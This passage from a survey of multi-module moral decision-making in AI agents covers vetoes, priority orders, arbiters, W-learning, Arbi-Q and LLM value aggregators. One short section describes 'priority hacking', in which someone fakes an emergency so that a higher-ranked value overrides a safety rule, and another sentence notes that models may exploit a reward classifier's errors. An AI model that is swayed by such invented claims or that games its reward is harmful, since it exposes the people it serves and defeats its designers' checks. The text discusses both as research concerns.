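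Designers of language-model systems do not always consider bargaining as an option. *MET* (2026) prompts a model to choose among five ways of handling moral uncertainty. These include committing to one framework, maximising expected value and avoiding the most harmful outcome, but none involves negotiation between theories.

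## Values that forbid actions instead of being traded off

Under a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one value makes up for any loss on another. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) points out that if an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries are exactly as bad as one death, which doesn't match most people's intuitions. A care robot using a weighted sum would hide medicine in its patient's food if the patient needed it badly enough and nothing else worked.

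A decision system can treat some values as limits on what the agent may do, instead of weighing them against other values. The moral argument for this is that some commitments are worth little if they give way whenever the stakes rise. A patient can't safely confide in a robot that will break a confidence for a large enough health benefit. The practical argument is that a separate list of prohibitions is easier to read, test and amend. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* describes a "flattening problem" in agents that merge their goals and their moral constraints into one policy. Outsiders can't tell why such an agent acted as it did, the people affected have nothing specific to challenge, and engineers have to verify the whole policy at once.

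*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) cites an early example, the "ethical governor" that Ronald Arkin and colleagues designed in 2009 to constrain lethal action by autonomous systems. The governor checked actions while the system ran and vetoed any that broke its rules.

### Four ways to set a limit

Designers use four main rules, which are easy to confuse because they often agree.

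| Rule | How it works | Care robot's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | A module bars certain actions outright, and another rule chooses among the rest | P, if a score of 0 counts as a veto |
| Threshold | An action must reach a minimum score on a value | P, if Health must be at least 6 and Autonomy then chooses |
| Strict priority | The top-ranked module chooses, and lower-ranked modules only break ties | T, R or P, if Health, Autonomy or Honesty comes first |
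| Maximin | The agent takes the action whose lowest score is highest | P, with a lowest score of 5 against 0 for T and R |

The first three rules avoid scale sensitivity. Multiplying Health's scores by ten doesn't change which option Health ranks first, and a designer can set each threshold in the module's own unit. But maximin needs a common scale, because it compares one module's score with another's. It also depends on where each scale starts, which doesn't affect how a weighted sum ranks the options. If Health scored the options from −7 to 3 instead of 0 to 10, with the same gaps between them, the lowest scores would be 0 for T, −1 for P and −7 for R, and the robot would tell the family.

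None of the four rules uses credences, so a doubtful value can have a large effect on the decision. Suppose the designer adds a module with a credence of 0.01 that treats repeated persuasion as coercion and scores P at 0. This module would barely change a weighted sum, but if a score of 0 is a veto, it rules out the only option the other modules had left open.

### When nothing is permitted

Deadlock can occur even when no module is unusual. Suppose Health and Honesty still veto only scores of 0, but the designer raises Autonomy's threshold to 6. Autonomy vetoes T (score 0) and P (score 5), and Health vetoes R (score 0). The robot has no permitted action, so its designer needs a fallback.

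Doing nothing, the obvious fallback, amounts to R here, which Health's limit rules out. Choosing the action that meets the most limits doesn't settle the matter either, because each of the three options meets two of the three. The robot could also choose the smallest breach. R is just below Health's minimum, and P is one point below Autonomy's. To say which breach is smaller, the designer has to compare points of Health with points of Autonomy, which again requires a common scale.

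Working systems differ in what they do when no option is fully acceptable. Alcaraz's taxi counts broken norms and takes the options with the fewest expected violations. Kolker and colleagues' planner picks the least unacceptable plan, and they contrast it with an earlier planner by Justin Svegliato and colleagues that may return no plan. Returning no plan is reasonable if a person can take over in time.

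### Why a single reward can't express these rules

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that an ordinary reward almost never reproduces the rule exactly, even with a huge penalty for forbidden actions. They consider rewards that are single numbers and depend only on the current situation and action. Such a reward expresses a rule if it ranks all possible policies in the same order as the rule does, in the same environment and with the same discount factor. Their theorem, a reinforcement learning counterpart of Harsanyi's theorem, is that if any such reward expresses a rule, some weighted sum of the modules' rewards does too.

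The care robot example shows why a strict priority order is not a weighted sum. Suppose only Health and Autonomy count, and Health comes first. Persuasion scores 6 for Health and 5 for Autonomy. A policy that tells the family 60% of the time and otherwise stays silent also averages 6 for Health but only 4 for Autonomy, so persuasion ranks higher. Any increase above 60%, however small, reverses this ranking. If the robot tells the family 60.1% of the time, for example, the Health average rises to 6.01, and the priority order ranks this policy above persuasion.

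No pair of weights can reproduce this. If Autonomy has a positive weight, persuasion starts with a lead that a small enough gain in Health can't overturn. If Autonomy has zero weight, persuasion has no lead. A very large weight on Health makes the mistakes rarer but can't eliminate them.

The exceptions are cases in which the rule does no work:

- A priority order reduces to one reward if, for example, all the modules rank policies identically.
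- Maximin does so only if one module's score is never higher than any other's, because the rest then never matter.
- A rule that maximises one value once another has reached a threshold does so if every policy meets the threshold, if none exceeds it, or if the two values rank all policies alike.

Maximin can also require memory. Suppose an agent can earn a point for either of two values at each step. To raise the lower total, it has to remember which value has fewer points. An agent that maximizes an ordinary reward doesn't need this memory, because at least one of its best policies ignores what happened earlier.

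The theorem is about the ranking of all policies, not just the best one. Any single policy that ignores the past and doesn't randomise is optimal under some reward. Skalse and Abate argue that the full ranking matters more in practice, because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy. In their view, the reward therefore also has to rank the imperfect policies correctly. They add that specialised algorithms can learn priority orders and thresholds, so designers should build the limit into the algorithm instead of encoding it as a penalty.

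Skalse and Abate identify another kind of limit that rewards handle badly, a limit on what must remain possible, such as the instruction always to be *able* to return to the starting point. For any one environment, a designer can write a reward that has this effect by listing all the situations from which return is possible, but no single reward works in every environment unless the instruction is vacuous. A rule that the care robot must never leave the patient unable to change their mind would have the same problem.

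### A moral module, a decision module and a guard

GRACE keeps the limits in its *moral module*, separate from the *decision module*, which picks the most useful permitted action. A *guard* checks this action before the agent carries it out. The decision module can be an existing agent of almost any design, including a language model.

The moral module reasons with explicit rules that link facts to types of action. A priority order, which may be incomplete, determines which rule wins in a conflict. The main example is a hypothetical therapy assistant that starts with two rules: protect private information, and follow the patient's explicit wishes. The second rule has priority.

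1. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Their location is private, so the moral module's only instruction is to protect it. The assistant can't send help without revealing the location, so it does nothing, and the guard lets this pass.
2. A *moral advisor*, such as a human overseer or an expert committee, objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The moral module adds this as a third rule and ranks it above privacy, the only rule that applied in the case.
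3. The patient sends the same message but asks the assistant not to intervene. The duty to report now overrides privacy, but nothing ranks it against the patient's wishes. The moral module permits both reporting and not intervening.
4. The decision module chooses to report, and proposes to call a number. The guard can block the call if the number doesn't belong to an emergency service.

In this example, the advisor can correct the assistant by stating a reason, and the correction applies to later cases. But the assistant learns the rule only after failing to act in an emergency. In the third step, the decision module has to answer the hardest moral question, though it may be an opaque neural network and its main job is to pursue the assistant's therapeutic goal. The guard can't decide between the two answers, because both are permissible.

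The guard's reliability also depends on how clearly it can identify the type of action a step belongs to. It can easily check a phone number, but it may only be able to estimate the probability that a sentence respects a patient's wishes.

So far, GRACE has two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* presents them as evidence that GRACE is feasible. GRACE's developers are still building the full system and plan to measure how much the moral rules reduce performance, how reliably the agent obeys them and how well it learns from real human advisors.

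### The Jiminy Advisor

Unlike GRACE, which gives one advisor final authority, the Jiminy Advisor has to reconcile several modules that represent stakeholders, such as a device's users, its manufacturer and the law. As Alcaraz notes, an agent that acts in real time can't wait for its stakeholders to answer messages, so the system stores each stakeholder's norms in advance and builds arguments from them.

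In the case that Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, work through, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana where it is illegal. The home can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. Five arguments bear on the police:

- **A (parents):** This is bad behaviour, so the home should tell the parents, and once they know, it should not call the police.
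- **B (the law):** A minor who smokes marijuana is breaking the law, so the home should call the police.
- **C (manufacturer):** The home should serve its customers and not report them unless the law requires it.
- **D (teenager):** If the use is medical, it doesn't count as illegal.
- **E (observation):** The use is recreational.

The same test as in AJAR determines which arguments are accepted. E defeats D, so the medical defence fails. B conflicts with both A and C, and nothing else decides between them. The accepted set can therefore be either B and E or A, C and E. If the use had been medical, D would have defeated B and settled the matter without any ranking of values.

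To break the deadlock, Liao and colleagues rank the values behind the arguments, with legality first, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, service to customers and health. Under one rule for comparing sets of values, a set ranks at least as high as another if, for each value in the other set, it contains one that is at least as important. The set containing B wins because it includes legality, so the home calls the police. Under a second rule, which compares the least important values, the two sets tie because both include health. The arguments make the conflict easy to follow, but resolving it depends on the ranking. If responsibility ranked above legality, the home would not call the police under the first rule.

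In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) reject both majority voting and a fixed ranking in which, say, the law always outranks the user. Their system first checks whether the stakeholders' arguments already settle the matter. If not, it combines norms from different stakeholders into new arguments, since one stakeholder may supply a fact or definition that another's norm lacks. It applies rules about which stakeholder has more authority in the context only if that fails too. Even then, two recommendations may remain equally justified.

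The method lets the system explain a decision by listing the arguments that survived and what defeated the others. A drawback is that stakeholders have to foresee the morally sensitive situations, although designers can add norms later.

### Judging a plan by looking back

The Jiminy Advisor takes the facts as given, but many prohibitions concern risks. Kolker and colleagues handle these with *hypothetical retrospection*, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The planner considers each possible outcome of a plan and checks whether there would be good reason, in hindsight, to regret the choice. Suppose a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug with a 50% chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, it may regret missing the chance to save lives. If it does the research and fails, it has no good reason for regret, because the risk was worth taking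 at the time.

The planner builds an argument for a plan from each of the plan's possible outcomes. An outcome of another plan attacks this argument if, by some moral theory, that outcome is better and the other plan also looked better before the outcomes were known. To score a plan, the planner multiplies each outcome's probability by the number of attacks on its argument and adds up the results. This total is the plan's *non-acceptability*, and the planner picks the plan with the lowest total. Theories can share a rank or be strictly ordered. If they are strictly ordered, an attack based on a lower-ranked theory fails when the plan under attack is better by a higher-ranked theory.

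The test case is an old dilemma about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. A delivery will come in 200 minutes. Hal has a 60% chance of dying in every ten minutes without insulin, while Carla has a 10% chance if he takes hers.

| Ranking of the two people's welfare | Hal's best plan | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Steal | 0.109 |
| Hal first | Steal | 0 |
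| Carla first | Wait at home | 0 |

When Carla is ranked first, Hal has to wait even though he will almost certainly die, because any risk to Carla outweighs everything that could happen to him. The zeros appear because a strict order blocks every objection on behalf of the lower-ranked person, so the planner's results no longer show the dilemma.

When Kolker and colleagues added a rule against stealing and gave it equal rank, Hal still stole the insulin, and non-acceptability rose to 0.237. When the rule allowed stealing with compensation, Hal left Carla as much money as he could, and non-acceptability was 0.147. But that run also ranked Carla's welfare below the other considerations, so the compensation may not explain the whole drop.

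The planner solved each version in under a tenth of a second, but the problem had only 286 combinations of situation and time. The number of possible histories can grow exponentially, and Kolker and colleagues recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

### Rescue robots that depart from their orders

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran a larger comparison of limits and trade-offs, using simulated rescue vehicles. Each vehicle has orders to save one particular victim but may come across others. The map is a 20 × 20 grid with five victims and five hazard zones, and entering a hazard zone breaks a norm. A victim is lost if the vehicle doesn't reach them within 45 time units.

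The five designs differ in when they change the plan along the way. The amoral agent only follows orders. The utilitarian agent picks up another nearby victim if doing so raises its score, which adds points for rescues and deducts them for deaths, hazards and time. The deontic agent follows orders but avoids hazards, and the utilitarian-deontic agent combines the two. The dutiful agent also limits its detours to those that still let it save the assigned victim afterwards.

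Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran each design on the same 1,000 random maps, once with hazard zones that slowed the vehicle down and once with zones that did not. The second condition shows the cost of the norm more clearly:

| Agent | Picks up other victims | Avoids hazards | Protects its assignment | Assigned victim saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
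| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

The three agents with the hazard rule never broke it, but the deontic agent lost about 19% of the victims it was ordered to save. Most of these victims were probably inside hazard zones, since the five randomly placed zones of 4 × 4 cells cover a little under a fifth of the grid. When hazards did slow the vehicle, the deontic agent saved its assigned victim more often than the amoral one (81.3% against 72.6%), because safe routes were often faster. A prohibition appears to sacrifice little performance when the forbidden actions are also inefficient.

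Without the slowdown, the dutiful agent rescued an average of 1.54 victims, while the utilitarian-deontic agent rescued 1.36. Both agents consider one detour at a time instead of looking for the best possible plan, and the dutiful agent's duty to the assigned victim stops some short-sighted detours. A restriction can't improve on the best possible plan, so the result supports giving limits to agents that plan poorly but is weaker evidence about agents that plan well.

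### Who writes the order?

These systems depend on rankings that they don't produce. In a short version of their article, Liao and colleagues say that the source of the Jiminy Advisor's priorities depends on the domain and that they take its norms as given. GRACE leaves the question to its moral advisor, and Kolker and colleagues leave the choice of theories to stakeholders. A weighted sum has a similar problem with its weights, but a small error in a weight usually has a small effect. Swapping the top two places in a strict order can reverse a decision, as in the smart home.

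People also rank values differently in different contexts. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model's choices as a *priority graph*, in which each value or instruction is a point and an arrow connects two points if the model favours one over the other in a given context. Creativity may come before factual accuracy for a novelist and after it for a researcher. The arrows can form a loop. Suppose the care robot ranks Health above Autonomy, Autonomy above Honesty, and Honesty above Health. If each module backs its favourite option, T beats R, R beats P, and P beats T, so the robot has no best option.

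An order that changes with context also lets people manipulate the agent. Tang and colleagues use the term *priority hacking* for inventing a situation in which a higher-ranked value seems to require what a safety rule forbids. If the care robot puts Health above Autonomy in emergencies, a relative who wants private information only has to claim there is an emergency. False claims can distort a weighted sum too, but under a strict order a single false claim about the top value overrides every value ranked below it.

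Tang and colleagues suggest that a model should check such claims against trusted outside sources, and return to a default order if the claims are false. They argue from examples and test neither the attack nor the defence. Checking facts can't settle a conflict in which everyone is telling the truth, and Tang and colleagues accept that some dilemmas may have no solution.

### What is left for the lower-ranked values?

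In a strict order, the second value matters only when options tie exactly on the first, which hardly ever happens with finely graded scores. In the care robot, all three modules give each option a different score, so whichever module comes first determines the choice alone. Uncertainty makes this worse, because almost every action slightly changes the chance of harm. If preventing harm comes first, the robot should always take the action with the lowest risk, even if that lowers the risk by only one in a billion and the patient loses all privacy.

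An absolute ban that covers any chance of a violation may forbid nearly everything. If the ban applies only above a certain probability, small risks can add up. A robot that is allowed to take actions with a 1% chance of breaking a confidence has about a 40% chance of breaking at least one after 50 such actions. To prevent this, the designer has to limit the total risk of the policy, not just the risk of each action.

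Thresholds leave more room for the other values. If the care robot must secure at least 6 points of Health and can then follow Autonomy, T and P both qualify, so it chooses P. With a threshold of 7, only T qualifies, so the robot tells the family. Whoever picks the number decides how much health the patient may give up for autonomy, which is the kind of trade-off the limit was meant to avoid.

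## An arbiter that decides which module to follow

A designer has to choose weights, thresholds or a priority order before the agent meets any case, and some researchers doubt that one formula can suit every case. Perhaps the care robot should follow Health when its patient refuses a vital heart drug, but Autonomy when the patient refuses a vitamin pill. An arbiter makes this judgement case by case. It may carry out the action that one module ranks highest, merge the answers of several modules, or change the modules' credences to suit the situation.

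### Layers of control in robots

Roboticists met the problem early because a robot's priorities can change within seconds. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) gives the example of a robot that hears a train while inspecting a railway track. Getting off the track becomes far more important than inspecting the last ten ties, but the robot still has to keep its balance.

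Brooks's *subsumption architecture* stacks complete control systems on top of one another. The lowest layer keeps the robot from hitting objects, the next makes it wander around, and a third sends it towards distant places that look reachable. All the layers run at once. A higher layer takes control by replacing the signals inside a lower layer with its own, and when it stops, the lower layer carries on as before. The robot therefore doesn't have to commit to one goal early on, and if a higher layer fails or is too slow, the lower ones still produce sensible behaviour.

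In this design, the engineer builds the arbiter into the wiring by deciding in advance which layers can override which, and under what conditions. That is manageable for a robot that explores a laboratory, but a care robot's engineer would have to foresee every situation in which Autonomy should override Health.

### Giving control to the module with the most to lose

Humphrys's *W-learning* keeps Brooks's idea that several modules could each run the robot alone, but makes them compete for control. Each module proposes the action it values most highly, along with a number *W*, its estimated loss if the robot follows another module instead. The module with the highest *W* takes control.

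The modules learn these numbers by losing. After each step, every module except the winner moves its *W* towards

$$Q_i(x,a_i) - \left[r_i + \gamma \max_b Q_i(y,b)\right]$$

The first term is the value that module *i* predicted for its own highest-valued action *a<sub>i</sub>* in situation *x*. The bracket is what the module got instead, which is its reward *r<sub>i</sub>* plus the discounted value of the new situation *y*. The update doesn't require the module to observe the winner's action, only the resulting reward and situation. The winner's *W* stays the same because its own action was carried out, so it lost nothing. Updating the winner's *W* would pull it towards zero until that module lost control again.

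W-learning can yield a higher total value across modules than following the module with the highest Q-value. Suppose one module assigns Q-values of 1.1 and 1 to actions A and B, and another assigns them 0 and 0.9. If the highest Q-value wins, the first module selects A, and the total is 1.1. Under W-learning, the second module wins and selects B, because it would lose 0.9 if A were chosen, while the first would lose only 0.1 if B were chosen. The total is then 1.9.

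Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, compared several methods using a robot in a simulated house. The robot had to vacuum dirt, put out fires, watch strangers, keep out of the family's way and return regularly to its plug. The overall score included 1 point for picking up dirt and 5 for putting out a fire.

| Method | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| One learner for the whole task | 6.3 |
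| Hand-written strict priority order | 8.6 |
| W-learning, with partial views | 13.4 |
| Learned switch between modules | 13.6 |
| W-learning, with the full situation | 14.9 |
| Module with the highest Q-value wins | 15.3 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 18.2 |

In *negotiated W-learning*, the modules look up their losses in their own Q-values instead of learning them over time. A randomly chosen module starts as leader. If another module would lose more from the leader's action than the leader stood to lose when it took over, that module becomes the new leader. This repeats until no module can displace the leader, which took 2.3 rounds on average with eight modules.

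The strict priority order did poorly because the best behaviour combined goals, for example by picking up dirt on the way to something else. The rest of the ranking is harder to interpret. Humphrys used a genetic search to find the best size of each module's rewards for the last two methods in the table and both forms of W-learning, while the learned switch had five modules with fixed rewards. Following the highest Q-value also beat two versions of W-learning. Humphrys attributed this to the house having few situations in which one module could lose little by giving way and help another a lot. He described a method that adds up the Q-values but did not test it, so the experiment doesn't compare W-learning with the weighted sum.

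W-learning also handles compromises less well than the small example suggests. Suppose the care robot multiplies each module's loss by that module's credence. Autonomy loses 10 points if the robot tells the family (T), or 4.5 after weighting, and Health loses 10 points if it stays silent (R), or 3.5 after weighting. Under negotiated W-learning, Autonomy wins and the robot stays silent. Persuasion (P) would limit the largest weighted loss to 2.25, but it is not chosen because it is Honesty's top-scoring option and Honesty never has the most to lose. The rule therefore does not minimise the worst unhappiness here, although Humphrys describes it as doing so.

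The rule is also sensitive to scale. Multiplying Health's scores by 1.3 is enough to give Health control, whereas the weighted sum changes its decision only when the multiplier reaches about 1.9. Humphrys used this sensitivity to make modules stronger or weaker.

### Arbi-Q: an arbiter with its own reward

The learned switch in Humphrys's comparison came from Long-Ji Lin, who proposed in 1993 that one learner should learn which module to follow in each situation. In *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, Simpkins and Isbell (2019) developed a similar method, Arbi-Q, to solve the problem of scale, so that programmers could combine modules written by different people without first adjusting the modules' rewards to match. In an earlier paper, Isbell and two colleagues had used an impossibility theorem about voting to argue for a "benevolent dictator" above the modules, but had not specified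 how the dictator would choose.

Arbi-Q repeats four steps:

1. The arbiter looks at the situation and picks a module.
2. The agent takes the action that this module scores highest, apart from occasional random actions during training.
3. The arbiter receives its own reward and updates its estimate of how well it pays to pick that module in that situation.
4. Every module receives its own reward and updates its Q-value for the action just taken.

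The arbiter does not use the modules' Q-values. If a programmer multiplies a module's rewards by ten, the module's highest-valued action stays the same, so the arbiter has the same choices with the same results.

Simpkins and Isbell tested this with a simulated bunny on a 5 × 5 grid. One module, FindFood, earned 1 point for eating and lost 0.1 for each step without food. The other, AvoidWolf, lost 1 point for meeting the wolf and earned 0.1 for each step without meeting it. The arbiter's reward was 1 for food, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. They compared Arbi-Q with an agent that added up the modules' Q-values, as in Q-decomposition.

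When the modules' rewards were comparable, the summed agent and Arbi-Q reached similar scores. When Simpkins and Isbell multiplied AvoidWolf's rewards by ten, the summed agent settled at a clearly lower score because avoiding the wolf now outweighed finding food. Arbi-Q's performance did not suffer, and it still learned to follow AvoidWolf when the wolf was close and FindFood when it was far away.

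This is good evidence that Arbi-Q removes scale sensitivity, which also follows from its design. It is weaker evidence that Arbi-Q makes better decisions, because the researchers measured both agents by the score they used as the arbiter's reward. Arbi-Q therefore trained directly on the test's criterion, while the summed agent trained only on the modules' rewards, which no longer reflected that criterion.

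Simpkins and Isbell acknowledge that the best action may not be any module's first choice, in which case Arbi-Q can't choose it. Without an Honesty module, the care robot's arbiter could pick T or R but never P, the only option acceptable to both Health and Autonomy. With all three modules it can pick P, but only by following Honesty, so someone reading a log of its choices would likely infer that it chose P for the sake of honesty, when the real reason was a compromise between health and autonomy.

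The arbiter may also need information about the whole situation, which loses part of the benefit of dividing the task. The bunny, the food and the wolf can be in 15,625 combinations of places, while each module deals with only 625. An arbiter with full information still has less to learn than a single agent because it chooses between two modules instead of four directions, but this only halves the table of values.

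### Merging the answers of five moral models

Arbiters for language models can write a new answer instead of picking a module's action. Dognin, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation*, built such a system at IBM. They started with five copies of one language model and used reinforcement learning to train each copy on a different moral value. The reward came from a classifier, a program that estimates how likely it is that an answer conforms to that value. On 5,000 new questions, the estimated conformity rose for every value:

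| Value | Original model | Model trained on that value |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 91.6% | 98.8% |
| Fairness | 85.2% | 92.4% |
| Sanctity | 78.4% | 93.1% |
| Care | 74.7% | 96.7% |
| Loyalty | 74.4% | 98.2% |

The same classifiers produced both the training rewards and these percentages, so the percentages show that the training succeeded as measured by those classifiers. A model that had learned to exploit a classifier's mistakes would also score well.

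When a user asks a question, all five models answer it. Another model, the aggregator, then reads the answers together with the user's *moral profile*, a list of numbers showing how strongly the user holds each value, and writes one reply. Dognin and colleagues trained the aggregator on 91,000 examples to reproduce reference answers that people had revised. They compared it with the original model, two Llama models that answered directly, and a Llama model prompted to merge the five answers. The trained aggregator scored best, and the model prompted to merge answers scored worst.

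The scores came from ROUGE, a family of measures that count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. Word overlap is weak evidence of good moral judgement. "You should not tell the family" contains every word of "You should tell the family" but gives the opposite advice. "Let her relatives know" gives the same advice but shares no words with it. Models that have learned the style of the reference answers also have an advantage. The trained aggregator was trained on thousands of these answers. The Llama models that answered directly had a few examples in their prompts, but the merger's prompt contained the five models' answers instead. The prompted merger may therefore have come last because of its wording rather than its judgement.

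The comparison also doesn't show whether the moral profile works as intended. Testing that would require asking the same question under different user profiles and checking whether the replies differ in the right way.

Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu (2026), in *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion*, present a successor that selects individual moral claims instead of merging whole answers. It works as follows:

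1. Five models, again with one value each, answer the question.
2. A small language model breaks their answers into short moral claims, and the system forms every possible pair of claims.
3. A classifier scores each pair on all five values, which gives five rankings of the pairs.
4. The system combines the rankings in 104 different ways, keeps the five combinations whose pattern of scores is most distinctive, and repeats the process up to six times.
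5. It averages the final five rankings, and the language model turns the top pair into a reply.

Wu and colleagues scored the answers with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of words, so paraphrases get some credit. The new system scored 0.910, compared with 0.873 and 0.875 for two versions of the earlier aggregator and 0.866 for the best single-value model. Merging the five whole answers scored 0.862, less than the best single-value model. Wu and colleagues think whole answers are hard to combine because they contain incompatible or repetitive claims.

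However, a pair of claims picked at random scored 0.883, higher than the earlier aggregator, so part of the improvement apparently comes from giving short answers like the reference answers. Using two pairs instead of one lowered the new system's score to 0.894. Wu and colleagues accept that the measure misses much of value alignment and that people need to evaluate the answers.

The system has also moved away from the original aim of fitting a particular user. Some of its combinations give extra weight to values whose scores follow an unusual pattern, but none does so for the values the user holds most strongly. Diversity helps when modules are meant to correct one another's errors, but an unusual pattern of scores doesn't make a value more important.

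### Three ways to use a pool of community models

The right way to combine modules may depend on what the user wants from the answer. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes a system with one large language model and a pool of smaller ones, which represent communities instead of single values. The default pool has six, trained on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. The large model uses their comments in one of three modes:

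- In *Overton* mode, named after the range of opinions that the public considers acceptable, it summarises all the comments in one reply.
- In *steerable* mode, it picks the comment that best reflects a value or group the user has specified, and bases its reply on that comment.
- In *distributional* mode, it answers once for each comment and averages the resulting probabilities, with weights such as each community's share of the population.

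Only the steerable mode picks one module to follow. For the care robot, Overton mode would set out the case for all three options and leave the decision to someone else. In distributional mode, if each module backed its favourite, the answer would be T with probability 35%, P with 20% and R with 45%. These probabilities represent the divided opinion reasonably well, but the robot still has to choose one option.

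In Overton mode, the system raised the share of relevant values covered in replies by an average of 68.5%. Human judges also found its replies more pluralistic than those of ChatGPT alone. In distributional mode, it reduced the distance between the models' answers and survey results from different countries by an average of 14.9%.

The steerable results are the most informative about arbiters. In one test, the models had to say whether a given value supports an action, opposes it or could do either. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

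| Method | Llama 2 13B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 21.0 | 60.0 |
| Large model, prompted to reflect diverse values | 27.9 | 65.9 |
| Pick one community model, then get its comment | 35.0 | 45.5 |
| Get all six comments, then pick one | 52.2 | 73.0 |

ChatGPT did worse with a module chosen from the question alone than with no modules. Both models did best when the choice came after every module had commented. An arbiter like the one in Arbi-Q picks a module without considering what each would do. An arbiter that first compares the modules' proposals may therefore be more reliable, but it has to run every module each time.

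The large model does not combine the communities' comments neutrally. On average, its replies reflected only 51.2% of the comments, and 33.8% of the sentences contained something that no community had said. This extra content may fill a gap, but it also means that part of the answer comes from the arbiter.

Designers can add a missing viewpoint without retraining the other models. Adding a model of Asian culture brought the system's answers 5.2% closer to surveys in Japan and India, and adding one of African culture brought them 6.7% closer to surveys in Nigeria and Kenya. But which models to include depends on the task. Replacing the political models with models of world cultures made the system worse at matching American opinion.

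### Credences that change with the situation

An arbiter can also keep the weighted sum and adjust the credences for each case, as Szabo and Modgil propose. They argue that people's general support for an ethical theory is a poor guide to how well the theory applies in a particular situation. They would lower a theory's credence for reasons such as too little time or computing power to apply it properly, uncertainty about distant consequences, and novelty. For example, a rule against vehicles in a park deserves less credence when an ambulance has to reach an injured person.

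In their method, a *contextual feature* is a number above 0 and up to 1 that expresses how well a theory can judge a given action under the circumstances. One version multiplies the theory's credence by all its features:

$$c_a(t) = \alpha\, c(t) \prod_l g_l(a,t)$$

Here *c(t)* is the original credence in theory *t*, *g<sub>l</sub>(a,t)* is feature *l* for action *a*, and *α* rescales the adjusted credences to sum to one. A more cautious version takes the lowest value among the original credence and the features, so a high value for one feature can't make up for a low value for another.

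In the firefighting robot example, utilitarianism starts with a credence of 0.6 and a rule-based theory with 0.4. Utilitarianism has a feature value of only 0.1 for saving the insulin, so its credence for that option falls to 0.13 under the first version and 0.2 under the second. Utilitarianism gives the insulin a score of 1 and the patient 0, while the rule-based theory gives the insulin 0 and the patient 3. Under the second version, saving the patient has the higher overall score, at 1.2 compared with 0.2 for the insulin.

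The robot would have saved the patient even without the adjustment, by 1.2 to 0.6, so the method doesn't change the decision in this example. It would if the rule-based theory scored the patient at 1. The insulin would then score higher than the patient without the adjustment, 0.6 to 0.4, but lower with it, 0.2 to 0.4.

The care robot could use the method if a fever had confused the patient, so that the refusal might not express a settled wish. Suppose its designer gives Autonomy a feature of 0.2 for all three options. The credences become 0.55 for Health, 0.14 for Autonomy and 0.31 for Honesty, and the robot tells the family because T scores 7.3 points and P scores 6.5. The adjustment is the same for every option, so it can't cause the Pareto violation that Szabo and Modgil found when credences differ between actions.

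The difficult question is where the 0.2 comes from. Szabo and Modgil don't claim that either formula describes how people do or should adjust their credences, but they suggest that an assistant could learn from conversation. In their example, Sally is choosing a holiday, and her assistant reminds her that she usually prefers good-value hotels. She replies that the carbon footprint matters more this time because she will hardly be in the hotel. The assistant can store that reason for later decisions. This would work less well for the care robot, because a confused patient may be unable to explain which values should count.

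### The arbiter's own objective

An arbiter needs some standard of a good decision to choose which module to follow. Critics can object that this standard brings back the single objective the modules were supposed to replace. Giving the arbiter several standards would only move the problem up a level, because something would then have to combine them.

The objection applies to Arbi-Q. Its arbiter's reward is 0.5 points higher when the bunny eats, and 0.5 points lower when the bunny is eaten, than on an uneventful step. Someone had to choose that trade-off, and a single agent could train on the same reward without any modules. Similarly, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, trained a Pac-Man agent that switches between two policies. One maximises the game's reward, and the other follows constraints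 learned from demonstrations. The arbiter that picks between them maximises a weighted mix of the two objectives, so the system still uses a weighted sum, but in the arbiter rather than in the policies.

One reply is that an overall objective is easier to write than a trade-off between modules. Simpkins and Isbell advise programmers to ask why the agent has its goals. The bunny finds food and avoids the wolf for the same reason, to live longer. An arbiter may also learn to meet such an objective more easily than a single agent can. In Humphrys's house, the learned switch scored more than twice as high as the single learner, though both were trained on the same overall reward.

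This reply is persuasive for finding food and avoiding wolves because both goals serve the same purpose, but health and autonomy may not. If a patient's control over their own life matters for its own sake, no further purpose determines how much health it is worth, so the designer has to put the disputed trade-off into the arbiter's reward.

W-learning only partly escapes the objection, because it needs no overall reward while it runs but depends on one when its designer tunes it. Its modules compete, and the size of each module's rewards determines which one wins. Humphrys chose those sizes by searching for the ones that produced the highest overall score, and he acknowledges that the search still needs an overall reward to guide it. Without that tuning, W-learning's decisions depend on the units that the modules' authors happened to choose.

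An arbiter can also learn from corrections instead of a reward. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an agent that learns priorities between obligations from a moral judge. In its main example, the agent is on a bridge and can hurry to rescue people from the water, but may push others off the bridge on the way. If the agent acts wrongly, the judge names the obligation it should have followed, and the agent applies that correction whenever the same morally relevant facts recur. Nobody has to decide how many points a rescue is worth, which helps because people can often agree on a particular case without agreeing on a general formula. The judge still needs a standard, however, and two judges with different standards would train agents with different priorities.

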